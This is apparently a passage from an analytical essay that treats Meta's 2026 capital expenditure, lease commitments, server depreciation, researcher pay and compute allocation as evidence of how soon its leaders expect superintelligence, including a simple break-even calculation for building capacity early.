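| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

Meta spent $19.8 billion in the first quarter, $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third, about $86 billion in all. It has to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 per cent more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its October forecast.

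These are very large sums, but they don't set Meta apart. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Meta's share of that total would be about 18 per cent in both years. If Zuckerberg had expected superintelligence much sooner than his competitors did, Meta's share might have grown. His competitors may all share his view, but companies also copy one another's spending out of fear of falling behind.

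Meta's best-known figure is its promise of at least $600 billion for data centres and infrastructure in the United States through 2028. Lazarus reports that Li, the finance chief, said this covered all of Meta's data-centre building and business operations in the country, including new hires, so part of it is ordinary salaries. If the count began in 2025 and Meta kept spending at the 2026 rate, capital expenditure alone would reach about $490 billion by the end of 2028. Some of that is outside the United States, but four years of American payroll and running costs could make up much of the difference, so Meta could probably keep the promise without spending faster than in 2026.

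Outsiders can learn more from how Meta pays for its building than from what it promises. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $0.8 billion in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion the following June, but Meta also doubled its cash and securities to $90.3 billion, so it still held slightly more than it owed. In October 2026 it said it would create a class of non-voting stock, so it could raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, as The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) explains.

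A company certain that its value was about to multiply would rather borrow than sell shares, because new shareholders take part of the gain. Meta's plan to sell shares therefore suggests some doubt, or at least a wish to share the risk. But Meta also needed cash for other reasons. It had just recorded a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement over teenagers' mental health, and a judge in New Mexico had ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, an order it plans to appeal.

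Meta's shares plunged in October 2025 when it announced that it would spend even more the next year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Zuckerberg went ahead anyway, even though much of his own wealth was in the stock. That is good evidence that he wanted the computing power, but it doesn't show what he expected it to do, or by when.

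### The argument for building early

Zuckerberg has explained why he would build so much without being sure when superintelligence will arrive. On the Access podcast, he said that if superintelligence were possible in three years but Meta had built as though it would take five, the company would be "out of position" on what he thought would be the most important technology in history. He said misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but the risk of building too slowly was higher. He also said Meta's survival didn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money.

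Zuckerberg made the same argument on Meta's October 2025 investor call, after listing other people's forecasts for superintelligence, which ranged from a few years to seven or more. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, he said, the apps and advertising business could use the spare computing power at a profit. Meta could also sell the surplus, since companies were asking to buy computing power almost every week. In the very worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take "some loss and depreciation" and slow construction until it needed the capacity it already had.

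A simple calculation shows how little confidence this argument needs. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence comes early, in three years and not five or more. Let *C* be the cost of the extra capacity, *s* the share of that cost Meta could recover by using the capacity for something else, and *L* the cost of being late. The possible losses are:

| | Superintelligence comes early (chance *p*) | It comes later (chance 1 − *p*) |
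|---|---|---|
| Meta builds early | None | *C*(1 − *s*) |
| Meta builds later | *L* | None |

Building early is the better bet when its expected loss is smaller, that is, when (1 − *p*) × *C*(1 − *s*) is less than *p* × *L*. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > *C*(1 − *s*) / (*L* + *C*(1 − *s*)).

Zuckerberg supplied a value for *C*, about $200 billion. He gave none for *L* or *s*, so any numbers for them are assumptions. Suppose that Meta could recover half the money and that being late would cost $1,000 billion, roughly four years of its revenue at the 2026 rate. Then *p* need only exceed 100 / 1,100, or about 9 per cent. If Meta could recover nothing, *p* would have to exceed about 17 per cent. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

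| Cost of being late (*L*) | Nothing recovered | Half recovered | Four-fifths recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| $500 billion | 29% | 17% | 7% |
| $1,000 billion | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| $2,000 billion | 9% | 5% | 2% |

In most of these cases, Zuckerberg could think early arrival unlikely and still be right to build for it. At a threshold of 9 per cent, he could believe that superintelligence was almost ten times as likely to come late as early. The calculation only sets a minimum, so his spending is compatible with either a low or a high probability of early arrival.

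The recoverable share matters a good deal. Meta assumes in its accounts that a server lasts five and a half years, so one that stands idle for two would keep about 64 per cent of its value. Buildings last much longer and would keep more. On those numbers, recovering half looks rather cautious. But chips improve quickly, so an idle server can lose value faster than it does in the accounts.

By July 2026 the recoverable share looked higher still. Zuckerberg said on Meta's call that month that other companies were offering to buy computing power from Meta "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If Meta could sell all its spare capacity at a profit, *s* would be above 1 and the threshold would disappear, because Meta would lose no money by overbuilding. Outsiders could then infer nothing from the spending about Zuckerberg's beliefs on superintelligence. But those offers came during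 a shortage. If AI disappointed everyone, Google, Microsoft and others would have spare capacity at the same time as Meta, and the price would fall just when Meta needed to sell.

The calculation assumes that extra computing power would get Meta to superintelligence on time, yet Meta had plenty of chips when Llama 4 fell short. If the extra capacity had only a one-in-five chance of making the difference, it would save Meta $200 billion on average instead of $1,000 billion, and the threshold for *p* would rise to 33 per cent with half the cost recovered. The amount at risk has also grown since the podcast. With $600 billion at risk, half of it recoverable, and a cost of $1,000 billion for being late, the threshold is 23 per cent.

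Zuckerberg's stated views would justify Meta's spending even if he saw only a small chance of AGI arriving early. He has told investors that he is happy with the laboratory's trajectory and that Meta's products would use any spare capacity. Outsiders who think Meta is unlikely to win and that its spare capacity would be worth little might infer from the spending that he thinks early AGI is fairly likely, but that inference depends on his own view of Meta's prospects.

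### How long the servers last

When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine and records a portion as a cost each year, called depreciation. The expected life is therefore a forecast that appears in the accounts and that auditors review, which makes it more interesting to outsiders than a speech.

Meta has lengthened its forecast of how long its servers will last from four years to five and then to five and a half, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. It made the latest change, which covers most servers and network equipment, in January 2025. Meta (2025) expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion, and Hudson Labs puts the resulting increase in profit at $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

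The longer useful life Meta assigns to its servers does not clearly show that it expects slow progress in AI. Rapid progress could make old machines useless, but it could also raise demand for computing power so far beyond what factories can supply that people keep using old chips, as they do in the present shortage. Meta also applies the figure to most of its servers, including machines that sort posts and choose advertisements and have nothing to do with superintelligence. It made the change five months before Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was coming into sight.

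Meta also has a strong reason to prefer long useful lives for its servers. Depreciation on $100 billion of servers is about $18 billion a year over five and a half years, but about $33 billion a year over three. Shortening the period now would greatly reduce reported profit, so it would be strong evidence that Meta expected its chips to age quickly. Lengthening the period raised profits, so that change is only weak evidence of what Meta expects.

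### Leases, power and the way out

Meta rents many of its data centres and must disclose how much it will owe on leases it has signed that have not yet started. That total was $35 billion in March 2025 and $58 billion in September, according to OpenCapital, a site that collects company data. A year later it was $356 billion. Meta separately reports the contracts it cannot cancel, most of them for cloud computing, servers and data centres.

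| End of | Leases signed but not begun | Other contracts Meta cannot cancel | Of those, due in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $183 billion | $238 billion | $48 billion |
| June 2026 | $279 billion | $349 billion | $82 billion |
| September 2026 | $356 billion | $455 billion | $121 billion |

Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing, gives the March figures. BTW Media reported the June totals. Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026) gives the September figure for the contracts. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives the September leases and the later sums due in 2027. The September total, which includes one smaller cloud agreement, is about $825 billion.

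Meta's leases grew sixfold in a year when Zuckerberg's public timeline hardly changed, so something else must have driven most of the increase. The most likely cause is demand for computing power, since Li told investors in October 2025 that Meta's needs had grown well beyond what it had expected a quarter earlier.

The length of the leases is weak evidence of when Meta expects AGI. They run from just over a year to 30 years, and the last of them begin in 2036. In July 2026 Meta signed another $68 billion of leases lasting 18 to 20 years, BTW Media reported. A company would want data centres in the 2040s whether it expected ordinary progress or superintelligence, since superintelligence would need them too. Landlords also want long leases because they borrow to build, and their lenders want years of guaranteed rent.

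Outsiders could infer more about Meta's doubts from the terms on which it can leave its contracts, but Meta does not disclose these in aggregate. It has disclosed some for Hyperion, the giant data-centre campus it is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80 per cent of the project and Meta 20 per cent, and put the cost of the buildings and their long-lived equipment at about $27 billion. Meta will rent the campus for a first term of only four years, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first sixteen years, it may have to pay the owners up to a fixed limit under a guarantee.

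Meta can thus leave Hyperion early, but at a cost. The four-year term suggests that Meta is unsure how much computing power it will want in the 2030s, since a tenant certain of needing the campus for twenty years would have less use for such a short lease. But Meta might have chosen four years for accounting reasons alone, because a company generally records a lease as a debt only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. The guarantee reassures the owners, who would struggle to find another tenant if Meta left because demand for AI had collapsed.

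Under one cloud contract in the March filing, Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of computing power over five years, but the amount falls if the supplier sells the capacity to someone else. This reduction corresponds to the recoverable share *s*. The contract makes up less than 2 per cent of Meta's commitments, and Meta discloses no similar clause for the rest.

Power contracts are weaker evidence. Meta has agreed to buy clean and renewable energy for periods of three to 25 years, but the agreements commit it to very little because they set no fixed or minimum volume and Meta will pay for what it actually buys. Their length reflects the life of wind and solar farms more than any view about AI. Some of the contracts Meta cannot cancel cover electricity for data centres, but Meta would also need that electricity to run Instagram's recommendations.

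### Buildings now, chips later

On the July 2026 call, Li explained how Meta decides what to commit to and when, which is more informative than any single contract. Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it was securing land and power but would leave "buying chips and other big-ticket items" until later. By then, she said, "We'll have turned over a lot of cards." Because buildings last so long, Meta could adjust its investment to the pace of AI adoption.

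In Zuckerberg's three-year example, superintelligence would arrive in 2028. If Meta were certain of that date, the chip shortage would give it a reason to reserve its 2028 chips early. Meta was keeping that decision open, which fits a company that thinks early arrival is possible but wants more evidence.

This doesn't mean that Meta had privately abandoned the optimistic case. A company preparing for superintelligence would also secure land, permits and power first, because they take years. Chips can follow once the building is ready, and buying them later gets the company better ones. The sums due in 2027 also kept rising after the July call, by about $40 billion in one quarter.

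Li also gave a reason for the spending that doesn't depend on superintelligence. She expected Meta's 3.6 billion users and millions of business customers to provide uses for the capacity "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". Frontier models would open further markets and might require still more capacity. By this reasoning, Meta would have built a lot of capacity even if its new laboratory had failed.

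### Researchers' pay

Technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Meta's vesting schedules could in principle reveal its AGI timeline, because if the company expected to finish the decisive work in two years, it would have little reason to pay staff to stay for a fourth.

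Meta has to publish what it pays its top executives, but not its researchers' contracts, so outsiders can't examine the researchers' payment schedules. Reports from the 2025 hiring campaign mentioned packages of $100 million but not the period they covered. Even a complete schedule would be hard to interpret, because a researcher with offers from three laboratories can demand early payment whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence, and a four-year schedule may be the company's standard practice.

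In October 2025 Li expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising expenses in 2026, after infrastructure, particularly because of AI staff hired during 2025. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and spent $1.2 billion on severance. Li said that, excluding severance, pay grew because of technical hires, "particularly AI talent". Meta was paying more for fewer people, and it valued the AI specialists most. This would make sense if Zuckerberg expected AI to do much of the work of the people who left, but also if he needed the money for data centres or if competitors had bid up pay for a few hundred researchers.

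### Risk factors

American companies must list their main risks in their annual reports. Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for 2024, lists these risk factors from page 14 and includes a warning that its AI efforts may not succeed. This warning is weak evidence of what Meta's leaders expect. Lawyers write risk factors so that shareholders who later lose money cannot claim they weren't warned, and a longer list gives the company more protection. Meta doesn't have to say how likely each risk is or when it might happen.

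Lawsuits are different because accounting rules require Meta to set money aside when it believes a loss is probable and can reasonably estimate the amount. So when Rijo reported that Meta had booked a reserve of undisclosed size for the New Mexico penalty, outsiders learned that the company thought it would probably have to pay something, even though it planned to appeal.

No rule makes Meta put a probability on superintelligence in the same way. The nearest equivalent is the value it gives its data centres in its accounts. If Meta came to believe that it would never earn back what it had paid for them, it would have to lower that value and report a loss. A large write-down would be good evidence that its hopes had fallen. Without one, outsiders can infer only that Meta expects to earn the money back, which it could do through advertising.

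### Who gets the computing power

How Meta divides its computing power between research and serving users ought to be the most direct evidence of its AGI timeline. A company that expected its AI to start improving itself within two years would want to give research as much as it could spare, while one that expected AI to remain a useful product would put more into serving users.

Meta has described this division without giving percentages. It said in January 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to the core business. In October 2025, Li said that spending would grow in every area in 2026 but that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs were "growing the most". Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that "a substantial amount" of computing power went towards training models, and that the rest went to products and other sources of revenue. Together these remarks suggest a shift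 towards the laboratory, but its share could be growing fast and still be small, and "substantial" could mean a fifth or a half. In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to use most of the computing power for people's own goals, again without giving a percentage.

Training models doesn't necessarily mean Meta is preparing for superintelligence. Meta needs a new model to answer questions in WhatsApp, and it would use much the same chips for that as for research on self-improvement. Outsiders could infer far more from a figure for how much computing power Meta's AI agents use to do AI research without people directing each step, but Meta has not published one.

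In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's apps and advertising business were running "in a compute-starved state" because the company was using many of its resources for "future things". Li confirmed that the core business could use more capacity profitably. Meta was therefore passing up money it was fairly sure of making in order to develop models whose returns it could not predict. The following July, buyers were offering more for Meta's computing capacity than the company had paid. Zuckerberg still thought it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because he expected to earn several times as much by selling intelligence that ran on it.

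Zuckerberg is unlikely to have made those choices if he expected language models to stop improving soon, so they are good evidence of his confidence in the method LeCun rejected. They are much weaker evidence of when he expected AI to surpass people in every way, because Meta could earn several times the price of a chip from a better assistant or a better system for choosing advertisements years before that happened.
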